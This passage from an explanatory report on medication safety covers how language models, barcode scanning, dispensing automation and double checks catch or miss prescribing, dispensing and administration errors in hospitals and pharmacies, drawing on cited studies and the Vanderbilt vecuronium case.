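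The models in both benchmarks date from 2025 or earlier and are well behind the best ones available at the end of 2026. Their failures are therefore weak evidence about what a current model would miss, but current models can probably also do the tasks that the older models did well.

### Pharmacists working with a model

The more useful comparison is between a pharmacist alone, a model alone and the two together. Ong and colleagues tested all three on 40 fictional hospital cases, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. Liu and colleagues ran the same comparison on their 213 real outpatient prescriptions, using Qwen3-14B, a small model that ran on the hospital's own server. Their software put the official package insert for each drug into the model's instructions.

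| | Pharmacist alone | Model alone | Pharmacist with model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ong and colleagues, planted errors** | | | |
| Errors found | 46% | 51% | 61% |
| Reported problems that were false alarms | 48% | 65% | 43% |
| **Liu and colleagues, real prescriptions** | | | |
| Inappropriate prescriptions found | 55% | 100% | 98% |
| Appropriate prescriptions wrongly flagged | 6.0% | 9.9% | 3.3% |

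The two false-alarm rows use different denominators, so they are not comparable. Within each study, the pharmacist with the model did better on both measures than the pharmacist alone.

In Singapore, the differences in errors found could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38). The pharmacists found 43% of dosing errors with the model and 52% without it. Ong and colleagues point out that dosing varies between regions and that the model had not learned from a curated set of drug references. The pharmacists may have relied too much on its advice, or this difference may also be due to chance. Adding the hospital's own drug guides improved the results of every model except Claude, which scored 49% with them and 51% without.

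The Shanghai improvement is too large to be chance, but it covers a narrow part of the review. In 51 of the 62 inappropriate prescriptions, the drug did not suit the recorded diagnosis. Eleven had a wrong dose, five duplicated another treatment, and some had more than one of these problems. The model was given the package insert, so much of its work was comparing two texts. Pharmacists working alone had to look up the same information themselves, which helps explain why the model cut their average time per prescription from 2.33 to 1.12 minutes.

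None of the 213 prescriptions contained a clinically significant interaction or a confirmed contraindication. This matters because, even with the package inserts, the model made false statements about ten prescriptions, and eight of these were about interactions.

The pharmacists helped by dismissing ten of the model's 15 false alarms, but they accepted the other five and rejected one genuine warning. Because the model had flagged every inappropriate prescription, the study could not test whether the pharmacists would catch an error that the model missed. It also could not show how they would behave in a clinic with fewer errors. Liu and colleagues estimate that if only 5% of prescriptions were inappropriate, instead of the 29% in their sample, about two-thirds of the model's warnings would be false.

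### What the record leaves out

A patient's whole record is harder to review than a single prescription. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested gpt-oss-120b, an openly available model that OpenAI released in August 2025, on the records of 277 adults in north-west England. A clinician judged that 206 of them had a medication problem needing action. The model flagged all 206 and raised false alarms about 12 of the other 71. But it identified every problem and proposed the right remedy, or correctly proposed nothing, for only 130 of the 277 patients (47%).

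The perfect detection rate is less reliable than it looks because the clinician saw the model's output while judging each case. The researchers ran the model several more times to estimate how much this mattered. Patients the model had passed the first time each had a more than one-in-three chance of being flagged on a repeat run. The researchers calculated that a repeat run would agree with the clinician in about 88% of cases, compared with 96% for the run the clinician had seen. The clinician had probably accepted some of the model's judgements that a fresh reviewer would have questioned.

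Of the model's 178 failures, only 25 were factual, such as repeated mistakes about the ingredients of one brand of heart medicine. In the other 153, the model generally had the relevant medical knowledge but applied it badly to the patient.

One woman had prescriptions for both 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg tablets of the blood-pressure drug ramipril. The model flagged this as a duplicate and advised stopping the smaller tablet, but her doctor intended a dose of 3.75 mg, which no single tablet provides. It also recommended that a frail 80-year-old woman restart all four heart medicines she had stopped nine months earlier. In another case, it correctly identified a contraceptive pill as unsuitable, but advised the patient to stop it before discussing an alternative.

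A clinician estimated that 92% of these failures would cause no harm or only mild harm if someone followed the advice without checking it. The worst was a recommendation to stop the heart drug verapamil at once, which did not account for the drug controlling the patient's heart rate.

Newer models may already avoid some of these mistakes. A model can learn how British doctors prescribe, which is enough to work out the ramipril dose. But the right advice on the four heart medicines depends on what the woman wanted and what she and her doctor had agreed. Normand and colleagues had only coded entries, without the doctors' notes. The notes would help when someone had written the reason down.

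Evidence from live care is encouraging but indirect. Normand and colleagues cite a trial of 39,849 visits to 15 Nairobi clinics, in which clinicians whose record system included a GPT-4o-based "safety net" made 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Patient-reported outcomes differed little between the two groups. The clinicians were treating the patients themselves, so the trial did not test pharmacist review.

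Together, the studies support using a model to compare orders with written facts. It can check whether the drug suits the recorded diagnosis, whether the dose is within the range on the label, and whether another prescription already serves the same purpose. A small model outperformed two junior pharmacists at these checks, and fatigue does not affect it. The evidence that models can assess drug interactions is weaker, so their advice on interactions needs checking against a drug database.

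Pharmacists are most clearly needed when the record is wrong, incomplete or missing the prescriber's reasons. A model can flag an unusual dose, but it can't tell that a specialist recommended it an hour ago if nobody recorded the recommendation. In the surgical intensive care unit, doctors and pharmacists reached agreement on about four in five of the pharmacists' interventions. Either side may have been right about the rest, and they could find out only by discussing the patient. A model could also question an order by messaging the doctor, but a busy doctor may find a message easier to dismiss than a phone call from a colleague.

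## Dispensing: filling, labelling and the final check

Once a pharmacist has approved an order, the pharmacy has to supply the right drug, strength, form and number of doses, with the right label. Nearly all of this is matching, so a machine has a better chance of replacing a person's check here than at the earlier steps.

### From the shelf to the ward

In a hospital pharmacy without automation, staff put deliveries on the shelves, a technician picks the doses for each order, and a pharmacist checks them. American hospitals often call this final check "verification" too, but it is separate from the earlier review of the order. In the final check, the pharmacist only has to decide whether the doses in the tray match the list.

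Automation can take over much of dispensing. A robot like the one at UCSF picks and packs doses itself. A carousel is a storage machine that directs a technician to the right compartment, and the technician scans the drug to confirm it. The pharmacy sends batches of common drugs to refill ward cabinets, and nurses later take out single doses. The nurse therefore makes the last pick, after the pharmacist's final check.

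Scanning works best with a barcode on every dose. According to Shermock and colleagues, Helsinki University Hospital did not yet have single-dose packs in 2023, so nurses scanned the outer package up to two hours before giving the medicine. That scan confirms that the nurse has the right package, but the nurse still has to get the right tablet to the right patient.

### What the final check misses

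In 2006 the pharmacist Jennifer Cina and colleagues published a study of 140,755 doses that technicians filled in a teaching hospital over seven months. Observers also looked for errors that pharmacists had missed when checking the doses. The counts below come from AHRQ's *Hospital pharmacy medication dispensing is highly accurate, but still inadequate*, and the rates are calculated from them.

| | In the study | Per 100,000 doses |
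|---|---|---|
| Technician filled the dose wrongly | 5,075 | 3,606 |
| Pharmacist caught the error | 4,016 | 2,853 |
| Error got past the pharmacist | 1,059 | 752 |
| – and could have harmed a patient | 249 | 177 |
| – and could have done serious harm | 70 | 50 |
| – and could have killed | 2 | 1.4 |

The pharmacists intercepted 79% of errors, a far higher share than the estimate for ordering errors in Boston. They may have done even better on the worst errors. Physicians judged 26 errors potentially life-threatening, including an adult-strength drug sent to a neonatal unit, and only two of the errors that pharmacists missed were in that class.

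But hospitals dispense so many doses that a small error rate still produces many errors. At 752 errors per 100,000 doses, a pharmacy that sends out 5.9 million doses a year would release about 120 wrong ones a day. If nurses caught a third of them, as they did in Boston, about 80 a day would reach patients, though most would cause no harm.

The error rate was highest, at 6%, when technicians filled carts with different drugs for each patient. It was 4.2% for cabinet refills, which made up two-thirds of all doses. AHRQ suggests that the variety of cart filling and the monotony of cabinet refills both lead to mistakes.

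### Why one way of scanning did worse

A pharmacy at a 735-bed teaching hospital introduced barcodes. It built a repackaging centre to barcode every dose that arrived without one, and set up three filling processes for different kinds of stock. *Medication Dispensing Errors and Potential Adverse Drug Events* (Poon, Cina and colleagues, 2006) compared 115,164 doses from before the change with 253,984 from after it. A research pharmacist inspected doses that had already passed the final check, which stayed the same throughout.

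The researchers counted separately the errors that a barcode should prevent: a wrong drug, strength or form, or an expired dose.

| Process | Stocking and picking | Scan when filling | Change in these errors | Change in those that could harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carousel, for common compact drugs | One dose per batch scanned at stocking; machine directs picking | One dose per batch | Down 93% | Down 86% |
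| Two-day supply, for less common drugs | By hand | Every dose | Down 96% | Down 97% |
| Open shelves, for bulky or refrigerated drugs | By hand | One dose per batch | Down 60% | Up to 2.4 times the earlier rate |

All 13 of the potentially fatal errors after the change came from the open shelves. They involved high-risk injected drugs such as heparin.

Scanning one dose from a batch is weak evidence that the others are correct. Suppose a technician takes 20 vials from a shelf, and two are a different drug that was misplaced there. A single scan has a one-in-ten chance of catching a wrong vial, and if it doesn't, the technician has a reason to trust all 20. Scanning every vial would find both wrong ones.

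When a barcode was hard to scan, some technicians also bypassed the check by copying and pasting its number into the software. Others handled two medicines at once and mixed them up after scanning. The hospital disabled pasting, limited technicians to one order per trip to the shelves, and asked the vendor to make the software require a scan of every dose.

Poon and colleagues conclude that pharmacies should scan every dose. Their carousel results support a slightly looser rule, since one scan per batch worked well there. But the carousel also used a scan at stocking and directed the technician to the compartment, which made stray doses in a batch less likely. Scanning once per batch is reasonable only if other safeguards like these keep the batch uniform.

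With barcodes, the overall error rate fell from 0.88% to 0.57%. The errors that barcodes target fell from 0.37% to 0.06%, while the rate of other errors stayed at 0.51%. The other errors were mostly wrong quantities and missing or wrong warning labels. Few of the wrong quantities could hurt anyone, but on the open shelves staff more often left off a label warning nurses not to give a potassium solution through a small vein.

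This was a before-and-after study on weekday shifts, and everyone knew its purpose. Those weaknesses could explain a modest improvement, but they could hardly explain a fall of more than 90%.

### Technicians in place of pharmacists

If the final check is only matching, a trained technician might do it as well as a pharmacist. Hospitals first tried this with trays of single doses, under the name "tech-check-tech". A review of the early evidence found ten studies, but only two reported how many errors each group caught. In those two, technicians caught 97% and pharmacists 94%. Both figures are well above the 79% in Cina's study, perhaps because people check more carefully when they know someone is testing them.

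Iowa tested the idea in community pharmacies in an 18-month pilot with refill prescriptions. The technicians' error rate was 0.22%, against 0.27% for pharmacists beforehand, and more than half of the errors concerned safety caps. But the 0.22% excludes the worst-performing pharmacy, which struggled with the new arrangement. Excluding it after seeing its results makes the technicians look more accurate, though its difficulties also suggest that success depends on how well a pharmacy prepares. Iowa now permits the practice, which it calls technician product verification. The Iowa Board of Pharmacy's *Technician product verification programs* limits the work to certified technicians and sets a ratio of pharmacists to technicians and standards for quality assurance.

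These trials compared how accurately people matched products, so they could not show whether pharmacists holding the finished bottle sometimes notice that the prescription itself is unsuitable. Losing that chance would matter less if the pharmacist had already reviewed the order properly and used the time saved to talk to patients, which the Iowa pilot also set out to encourage.

### One mistake, many doses

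A technician who picks the wrong vial usually makes one error, but loading the wrong drug into a robot or cabinet drawer, or putting the wrong barcode on a batch, can cause the same error for every patient who receives a dose from it.

Suppose a pharmacy relabels tablets in runs of 500 and mislabels one run in 10,000. The average error rate is only one dose in 10,000, but the errors come 500 at a time, so a monthly audit would usually find none. Every later scan, including the one at the bedside, would also miss them, because the barcode identifies the drug that should be in the packet.

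A human check is therefore far more useful at the start of the run than at the end of the line. Comparing the first tablets and their new label with the original bottle protects all 500 doses, while a pharmacist inspecting one patient's tray protects only that patient. Repeated errors do have the advantage that staff can trace and recall the whole batch once anyone notices a strange-looking tablet.

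### The vecuronium death at Vanderbilt

Ward cabinets create a different risk because nurses can use an override to take a drug before a pharmacist has reviewed the order. US hospitals generally limit overrides to urgent drugs, but the Helsinki hospital had not yet done so in 2023.

On 26 December 2017, Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old recovering from bleeding in the brain, was waiting for a scan at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. She was claustrophobic and asked for something to calm her. Her doctor ordered Versed, a brand of the sedative midazolam, and a pharmacist approved the order within minutes. Ten minutes later, the nurse RaDonda Vaught took vecuronium from a ward cabinet instead. Vecuronium paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing. After Vaught injected it, Murphey's heart stopped. Staff restarted it, but she had suffered brain damage and died the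 next day.

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a nonprofit that collects error reports, reconstructed the case from a federal inspection. The table follows ISMP's *Safety Enhancements Every Hospital Must Consider* (2019), except for the detail about the missing scanner, which comes from ECRI's *Criminalization of human error and a guilty verdict*.

| Check | What happened |
|---|---|
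| Pharmacist's review | The pharmacist approved the right drug; nobody had ordered or reviewed vecuronium |
| The patient's list in the cabinet | Vaught typed "VE", but the cabinet was searching generic names, so Versed did not appear |
| Block on unreviewed drugs | She used the override, typed "VE" again and took the first result |
| Warning on the screen | A red box said the drug should go with an urgent order, but the cabinet still opened |
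| Rules for high-alert drugs | Vecuronium was on the hospital's list, but removing it by override required no extra precaution |
| Reading the vial | She read the mixing directions on the back but not the name on the front, and missed or misunderstood a warning near the cap |
| Recognising the drug | Vecuronium came as a powder, while Versed is a liquid |
| Barcode scan before the dose | The radiology unit had no barcode scanning |
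| Watching the patient | Vaught left for another task; a technician looked in through a camera too blurred to show breathing |

At UCSF, an overdose passed the scan because the order was wrong. In Vaught's case the order was right, and a scan would have shown that the vial did not match it. She had several chances to notice the mismatch, but she already believed the vial contained Versed. She was also training a new nurse and talking as she searched the cabinet.

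Prosecutors called the override reckless. Vaught told the state nursing board that the hospital had instructed nurses to use overrides to get round delays after a software upgrade, and that "overriding was something we did as part of our practice every day". KFF Health News' *In Nurse's Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears 'Heavy' Responsibility for Patient Death* reports that Vanderbilt has neither confirmed nor denied this, but that another former nurse there testified to the delays and the overrides. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurse's criminal case shows risks of regular health tech overrides* reports Vaught's statement that Murphey's care alone had needed at least 20 overrides in three days. If so, the red box had become as routine for nurses as the warnings that doctors click past when ordering.

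A jury convicted Vaught of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect in 2022, and the court sentenced her to three years' probation. The hospital received no punishment, although an investigator testified that the state health department thought the hospital bore a "heavy burden of responsibility".

Vanderbilt took vecuronium off its override list. Its published plan, in CMS's *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018), also tightened the monitoring of patients after high-alert drugs and during transport. Monitoring might have saved Murphey after the injection, but it would not have prevented the injection. When inspectors visited in November 2018, staff could still type "RO" at a cabinet, bring up rocuronium, another paralysing drug, and take it by override.

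Hospitals can't block access to paralytic drugs, because doctors need them within moments to put a breathing tube into a patient. ISMP recommends sealing them in intubation kits and having a second person check certain overrides at the cabinet. It also recommends that the screen require the nurse to confirm that the patient is, or will be, on a ventilator. This question is better than a general warning because it makes no sense to a nurse who thinks she is fetching a sedative.

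ISMP also asked manufacturers to require at least five letters in a search. Between Vaught's arrest in 2019 and the spring of 2022, hospital staff reported at least seven more mix-ups after searches of three letters or fewer, according to KFF Health News' *At US Hospitals, a Drug Mix-Up Is Just a Few Keystrokes Away*. One involved the same two drugs. Three letters might not be enough, since "VER" also matches verapamil, a heart drug, but few cabinets hold two drugs that share their first five letters.

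The longer search can slow nurses down. One nurse spent almost 20 minutes looking for the anti-inflammatory Solu-Medrol because she had left out the hyphen. Of the two large manufacturers, Omnicell added the five-letter search in 2020 but left it off by default, while BD planned to make it standard later in 2022, with an option to turn it off.

### Label directions written with a language model

The pharmacy also has to tell the patient how to take the medicine. Doctors often write directions in shorthand, which a pharmacy technician retypes in plain language for a pharmacist to check. Small mistakes can be fatal. For example, if the label says "daily" when the doctor wrote "weekly", methotrexate can destroy a patient's blood cells.

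*Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* (Pais, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes MEDIC, an early attempt by the online pharmacy Amazon Pharmacy to automate this work. MEDIC suggests directions to the technician. Mohsen Bayati, one of its designers, explains in Stanford University's *AI 'copilot' reduces prescription errors that put patients at risk* (2025) that the team did not simply ask a language model to translate because ordinary training hardly penalises a model for changing "weekly" to "daily", since the two sentences are almost identical.

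MEDIC therefore gives its language model a narrow job between two sets of rules:

1. Hundreds of rules written with pharmacists expand abbreviations and tidy the doctor's text.
2. A small language model picks out the parts of the direction, such as the verb, dose, route and frequency, exactly as the doctor wrote them. Experts labelled 1,000 real directions for its training, and the team recombined their parts into 10,000 artificial ones.
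3. More rules assemble the parts into a sentence, filling some gaps from a drug database.

The system makes no suggestion if the model finds two values for one part, a dose without a verb, no frequency, or no stated dose for a tablet or capsule. It also makes none if the parts contradict the database, as when the text says "apply" and the drug is a tablet. In all these cases, about 20% of the total, the technician writes the directions alone.

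Pais and colleagues had experts review suggestions for 1,200 prescriptions and count the errors that could have led to a near miss, an error that the pharmacy corrects before it reaches the patient. A general-purpose Claude model of the time made 4.38 times as many of these errors as MEDIC, even with ten examples in its instructions. A model trained on 1.5 million past directions made 1.51 times as many as MEDIC.

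But on the 80% of prescriptions for which MEDIC made a suggestion, the heavily trained model made only 0.58 times as many errors as MEDIC. MEDIC's advantage came entirely from making no suggestion on hard cases, which the other model answered confidently and often wrongly. The overall comparison also slightly favours MEDIC, because it counts no errors for the prescriptions left to technicians, who make mistakes too. These models are now old, so the ratios are a poor guide to how a current model would perform.

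Amazon then used MEDIC in its working pharmacy, where pharmacists still checked every prescription. Near misses involving directions fell by 33% compared with the previous software. This is encouraging, but an error counts as a near miss only if a pharmacist catches it. If 300 wrong directions reached the pharmacists and they caught 80%, for example, there would be 240 near misses. That number could fall because fewer errors reached the pharmacists or because the pharmacists caught a smaller share of them.

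| | Wrong directions | Near misses | Reach patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 300 | 240 | 60 |
| Afterwards, if technicians make fewer errors | 200 | 160 | 40 |
| Afterwards, if pharmacists check less carefully | 300 | 160 | 140 |

Near misses fall by a third in both cases. The first explanation is more likely at Amazon, given how well MEDIC did in the expert review, but the trial did not measure errors reaching patients. Live results also matter for MEDIC's second function, which compares the technician's text with the doctor's. It flagged 95.1% of errors in a test on old records but did not match that figure in daily use.

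MEDIC covered electronic prescriptions with simple directions. Faxes and more complicated schedules, such as one tablet in the morning and two at night, carry a higher risk of error. A clear label does not prevent the wrong drug from being dispensed, and *Using AI to improve medication safety* (Westbrook, Wabe and Raban, 2024) argues that reducing patients' medication errors will require interventions that go further than MEDIC.

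### What a scan leaves to a person

Scanning every dose is better than a pharmacist's visual check at confirming which drug is in the tray. In the two-day supply process, potentially harmful errors of the kind barcodes target fell from about 350 to 10 per 100,000 doses after scanning was introduced. Pharmacists inspected the doses in both periods, so nobody measured scanning alone. If they still caught 79% of the errors that reached them, scanning without their check would let through about 48 errors per 100,000 doses, roughly a seventh of the rate when pharmacists checked without scanning.

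By that estimate, a human check would still add some benefit, but little for the effort of inspecting 100,000 doses. That time is better spent checking what barcodes do not cover. A barcode identifies only the package, so a technician can scan the right bottle and then count tablets from another. In *Designing Human-Centered AI to Prevent Medication Dispensing Errors*, pharmacists describe opening the bottle and comparing the tablets with a reference picture. They also point out that some pharmacy software accepts only one product code per prescription, even when staff fill it from two different products.

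Image recognition could take over part of this. The software in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, a randomised experiment, compared each tablet's imprint, colour, shape and score line with those of the prescribed drug. Because such a check uses the tablet's appearance instead of the barcode, it could catch a mislabelled run that scanning would miss, but it would be little help with a clear liquid in an unlabelled syringe.

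Staff must still handle the exceptions. A technician can inspect a dose that will not scan, count the doses, check the warning labels and approve the first packets of a relabelled batch. An override needs someone who can judge whether this patient should have this drug now, and a pharmacist may need to call the doctor about directions that the software cannot interpret. Each exception needs an approved procedure that staff can follow quickly. Without one, people under pressure will improvise, as the technicians did when they pasted in barcode numbers.

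## Giving the dose: barcode scans, double checks and the nurse

A nurse giving a medicine is usually alone with the patient, and nobody can take back a dose once it has been swallowed or injected. This is largely why staff in Boston caught so few of the errors made at this step. A bedside check has to catch an error in the minute or two before the patient gets the dose. For this, hospitals rely mainly on a barcode scan, a second nurse, or both.

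### What a bedside scan compares

*Efficiency and Usability of a Near Field Communication-Enabled Tablet for Medication Administration* (Landman, Neri and colleagues, 2014) describes the scan at Brigham and Women's Hospital. The nurse scans the medicine, the patient's wristband and her own badge, and the software warns her if the medicine, dose, route or time doesn't match the patient's orders. She can then correct the mistake or override the warning.

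The nurse still has to count the tablets or measure the liquid. Hospitals differ in how nurses record several identical tablets for one patient. *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration* (van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues, 2017), the plan for a study of four Dutch hospitals, describes both methods. Nurses at two of the hospitals scan one tablet and type in the number, while the procedure at the other two is to scan every tablet.

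In *The impact of a hospital electronic prescribing and medication administration system*, Jheeta and Franklin (2017) observed a London ward for older patients as it moved from paper charts to electronic ones without barcodes. The table lists four errors from that ward alongside some other common ones.

| Mistake | Would a scan reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Another patient's tablets | Yes, if the nurse scans the wristband on the patient's wrist |
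| Slow-release venlafaxine instead of the ordinary form | Yes |
| Five 5 mg tablets of metolazone instead of half a tablet | Only if the software checks the number |
| 2.5 ml of morphine solution instead of 1.25 ml | No, because it is the right bottle |
| Atropine drops put in the eyes instead of under the tongue | No, for the same reason |
| An infusion running too fast | No, unless the pump is linked to the order |
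| A wrong order that the nurse carries out exactly | No, because everything matches |

A scan also doesn't prove that the patient took the medicine. One of the Dutch hospitals instructs nurses to leave a sleeping patient's medicine at the bedside, record it as given, and check at 2 a.m. On the London ward, 14 of 557 electronic entries recorded a dose as given when it had not been.

### How much scanning reduces errors

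The best-known trial is *Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration* (2010), led by Poon, who also led the study of barcodes in the pharmacy. Observers at an academic hospital watched nurses give 14,041 doses on units with and without the bedside system. They also reviewed 3,082 transcribed orders.

| | Without the system | With it | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
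| Doses with an error other than timing | 11.5% | 6.8% | Down 41% |
| Potential adverse drug events, timing aside | 3.1% | 1.6% | Down 51% |
| Transcription errors | 6.1% | None | Down 100% |

Early and late doses also fell by 27%, but the rate of potentially harmful timing errors did not change significantly. Excluding timing errors, the system prevented about 15 potentially harmful errors per 1,000 doses, while about 16 per 1,000 still occurred. The trial measured potential harm, so it cannot show how many patients avoided an injury.

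The system combined scanning with an electronic chart, which explains why transcription errors disappeared. The chart may also have prevented some of the bedside errors. Jheeta and Franklin's results suggest that a chart alone does less. Errors on the London ward fell from 4.2% to 3.4% of doses, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the study covered fewer than 1,000 doses, too few to rule out a useful improvement.

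A study at a Dutch university hospital found a much smaller overall effect. Jessurun, Hunfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of automated unit dose dispensing with barcode scanning on medication administration*, observed six wards before and after the hospital introduced bedside scanning and a pharmacy robot that packs single doses. The share of doses with an error fell from 19.5% to 15.8%, but potentially harmful errors fell from 3.0% to 0.3%.

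The two hospitals' results are closer than they look. Jessurun and colleagues counted errors of technique and handling, such as giving an injection too fast or failing to shake a suspension, and scanning can do little about most of these. Those errors went from 135 in 1,490 doses to 158 in 1,630. All other errors fell from 12.1 to 7.0 per 100 doses, a 42% drop that is almost the same as Poon's. Regrouping errors after the fact can make a result look better than it is, and Poon's count may include some errors of technique too. Even so, the type of error researchers count clearly has a large effect on how well scanning seems to work.

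The Dutch hospital already had electronic orders and charts, so it had fewer problems left for the new system to solve. Its nurses also scanned only 55.9% of medicines and 13.6% of wristbands.

That low scanning rate makes the 90% fall in potentially harmful errors hard to attribute to scanning. If scanning had prevented every harmful error in the doses that nurses scanned and nothing else had changed, the rate would have fallen to about 1.3%, not the 0.3% observed. The robot probably helped. Two of the researchers also rated the severity of the errors, which could have biased the result.

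After the change, nurses made errors with 13.0% of scanned doses and 19.5% of unscanned ones. This comparison also exaggerates the benefit of scanning, because 30 of the 140 faulty unscanned doses were omissions, and a nurse who forgets a dose doesn't scan it. Without omissions, the rates are about 12.7% and 16.0%, which halves the gap.

Jessurun and colleagues report that bedside scanning usually reduced errors by 30–60% in studies. They also cite two Danish studies that combined scanning with automated packing and found much larger effects, but only for oral medicines. Recent reviews are more cautious. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses to Reduce Medication Administration Errors* describes two Australian studies in which electronic medication systems reduced errors by a modest but significant amount. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of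 Barcode Technologies*, a review of interviews and observations, found that interruptions and poor fit with nurses' work easily undermine the gains in accuracy. Mahmoud, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2025) have published plans for a UK evaluation in *Impact of barcode medication administration on patient safety in UK hospital settings*.

### Most warnings are about something else

Bedside warnings can become as routine as the ones doctors see when ordering drugs. Barakat and Franklin (2020), in *An Evaluation of the Impact of Barcode Patient and Medication Scanning*, watched nurses on a London surgical ward scan 243 doses soon after the ward started using barcode scanning. The software gave 14 warnings. One was about a real error, in which the nurse had picked antibiotic tablets when the doctor had ordered an injection.

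In seven of the other 13 cases, the software could not identify the dose from its barcode. Three involved variable doses that the nurse had to type in. In two, the patient needed half a tablet, which the software flagged as an overdose, and in one the dose was early. A nurse who has seen several false overdose warnings for half-tablets may well dismiss a true one.

Hospitals can remove many of these warnings by adding missing products to the database and stocking tablets in the strengths that doctors order. This probably determines whether nurses read the important warnings.

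Scanning didn't lengthen the drug rounds, and it made identity checks more common. Nurses checked the identity of all 43 patients on the ward with scanners, compared with 35 of 47 on a similar ward without them. But some nurses seemed to think they no longer had to check details such as expiry dates.

### Workarounds

A workaround is a way of completing a task that skips or defeats a built-in check. In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008) identified 15 types of workaround and 31 probable causes, using observations, interviews, meetings and computer logs from five US hospitals.

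Some nurses kept copies of patients' wristband barcodes on doorframes, carts, clipboards or belt rings, and scanned those instead. Others scanned one packet four times when a dose needed four packets, so a different drug in one of the other three would have gone unnoticed. Some scanned medicines for several patients, then carried them all on one cart.

The causes were often outside the nurse's control. Patients chewed or soaked their wristbands, batteries died, and the pharmacy sent two 20 mg tablets when the scanner would accept only one 40 mg tablet. Some computer carts were too big for the patients' rooms, so nurses left them in the corridor and took only the scanner inside, where they could not see a warning that the medicine was for someone else.

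Replacing barcodes does not necessarily make scanning faster. Landman and colleagues had 20 nurses try a tablet computer that reads electronic tags by touch. The nurses liked it, but a simulated round took them 202 seconds with it and 182 with barcodes. The difference could be due to chance, and the nurses had years of practice with barcodes but about three minutes with the tablet.

Workarounds were associated with medication errors in a study of four Dutch hospitals, reported in *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration* (van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues, 2018). Observers watched nurses give 5,793 doses and saw at least one workaround in nearly two-thirds of them. The odds of an error were about three times as high when there was a workaround (adjusted odds ratio 3.06, 95% confidence interval 2.49 to 3.78).

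Workarounds plausibly cause errors, but the number probably overstates how many. Omitted doses made up 78% of the errors. The study plan lists "nurse forgets patient" as an example of a workaround, but forgetting a patient also means omitting a dose, so the same event could count as both a workaround and an error. Being rushed may also lead a nurse both to skip scans and to make mistakes, without the skipped scans causing the mistakes.

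A later analysis of the same doses, *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* (van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues, 2020), supports the idea that workload matters. The odds of a workaround were 5.6 times as high when each nurse had six or more patients, and 3.6 times as high in the late evening as in the early morning. Nurses' experience made no significant difference.

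The staffing result may partly reflect differences in the hospitals' software and rules, because it compares only two hospitals that averaged six or seven patients per nurse with two that averaged four or five. Whether the cause is staffing or software and rules, telling nurses to be more careful would be a poor response.

### What scanning records reveal

Because the software logs every scan, a hospital can calculate the share of doses that nurses scan and break it down by ward, hour and medicine. On the ward Barakat and Franklin studied, nurses scanned 95% of the doses that had a usable barcode. Of the 12 they missed, 11 were injections of enoxaparin, a drug that prevents clots. Nurses had prepared these in the medicines room, and most had left the box with the barcode there. The overall rate would not show a manager that nearly all the missed scans involved one drug prepared in one room,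 a problem that putting a barcode on the syringe itself might solve.

The Rotterdam nurses scanned medicines about four times as often as wristbands, so the system checked for the wrong drug far more often than for the wrong patient.

Override logs record the nurse's stated reason for going ahead without a matching scan. In one month at four of the hospitals that Koppel and colleagues studied, nurses overrode the system for 10.3% of medicines and 4.2% of patients. For about three-quarters of the medicine overrides, the only reason logged was that the barcode would not scan. A hospital can see from this that something is failing, but someone still has to visit the ward to find out whether it is the label, the scanner or the network.

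A copied barcode is harder to find because it scans like the original. Barakat and Franklin saw nurses use barcode stickers from the notes to identify three patients in side rooms, where infection rules did not allow the cart. The nurses also read those patients' wristbands, but the log would look the same if they hadn't. The order and timing of scans can suggest that a nurse is using copies. For example, a nurse who scans four patients in four different rooms within ten seconds is almost certainly scanning copies.

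Direct observation finds much more. Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021) summarises a Norwegian study in which observers watched 44 nurses give 884 medicines and saw departures from policy in more than half of the observations. Hospitals that set a scanning target also need some observation, because if a manager demands 100% without replacing damaged wristbands, more nurses may scan barcodes on doorframes instead.

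### When a second nurse checks

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines, particularly for children. The second check is not always independent. In a "primed" check, the second nurse already knows the first nurse's answer and only confirms it.

Jheeta and Franklin describe a case where an independent check could have caught an error. A doctor had ordered 2.5 mg of morphine, and the solution contained 10 mg in 5 ml, so the right volume was 1.25 ml. The nurse drew up 2.5 ml, twice the ordered dose. A second nurse checked the syringe while a student watched, and neither noticed the error. The number 2.5 appeared in both the order and the syringe volume, which probably made them seem to agree. If the second nurse had calculated the volume before looking at the syringe, she would have expected 1.25 ml.

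In the largest direct test, *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), Johanna Westbrook and colleagues observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to 1,523 children in hospital in Australia. The nurses nearly always double-checked when required, but rarely independently. These non-independent, or "primed", checks were no better than a single nurse's check at reducing the number or severity of errors, according to the abstract reproduced in IVTeam's *Double checking and medication administration errors full text*. Double checks took 6.4 minutes on average.

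Nurses also did some double checks that the rules did not require. Patient Safety Learning's *Associations between double checking and medication administration errors* (2020) notes that errors were less likely and less serious in those cases. Perhaps nurses pay more attention when they ask for help because they are unsure. The nurses who ask may also be more careful in general, and an observational study cannot easily separate these explanations.

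An earlier systematic review led by Koyama, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), found 13 studies, few of them randomised. It concluded that there is insufficient evidence that double checks reduce errors or harm, as reported in Patient Safety Learning's *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020). Most of the studies that compared double with single checking did not establish whether the checks were independent. They therefore tested a mixture of independent and primed checks, in which many primed checks could hide the benefit of independent ones.

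ISMP made a similar point in its reply, *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, which accepted that good studies are lacking but still recommended the judicious use of independent checks. This is reasonable, but the Australian results suggest that requiring double checks isn't enough to make them independent.

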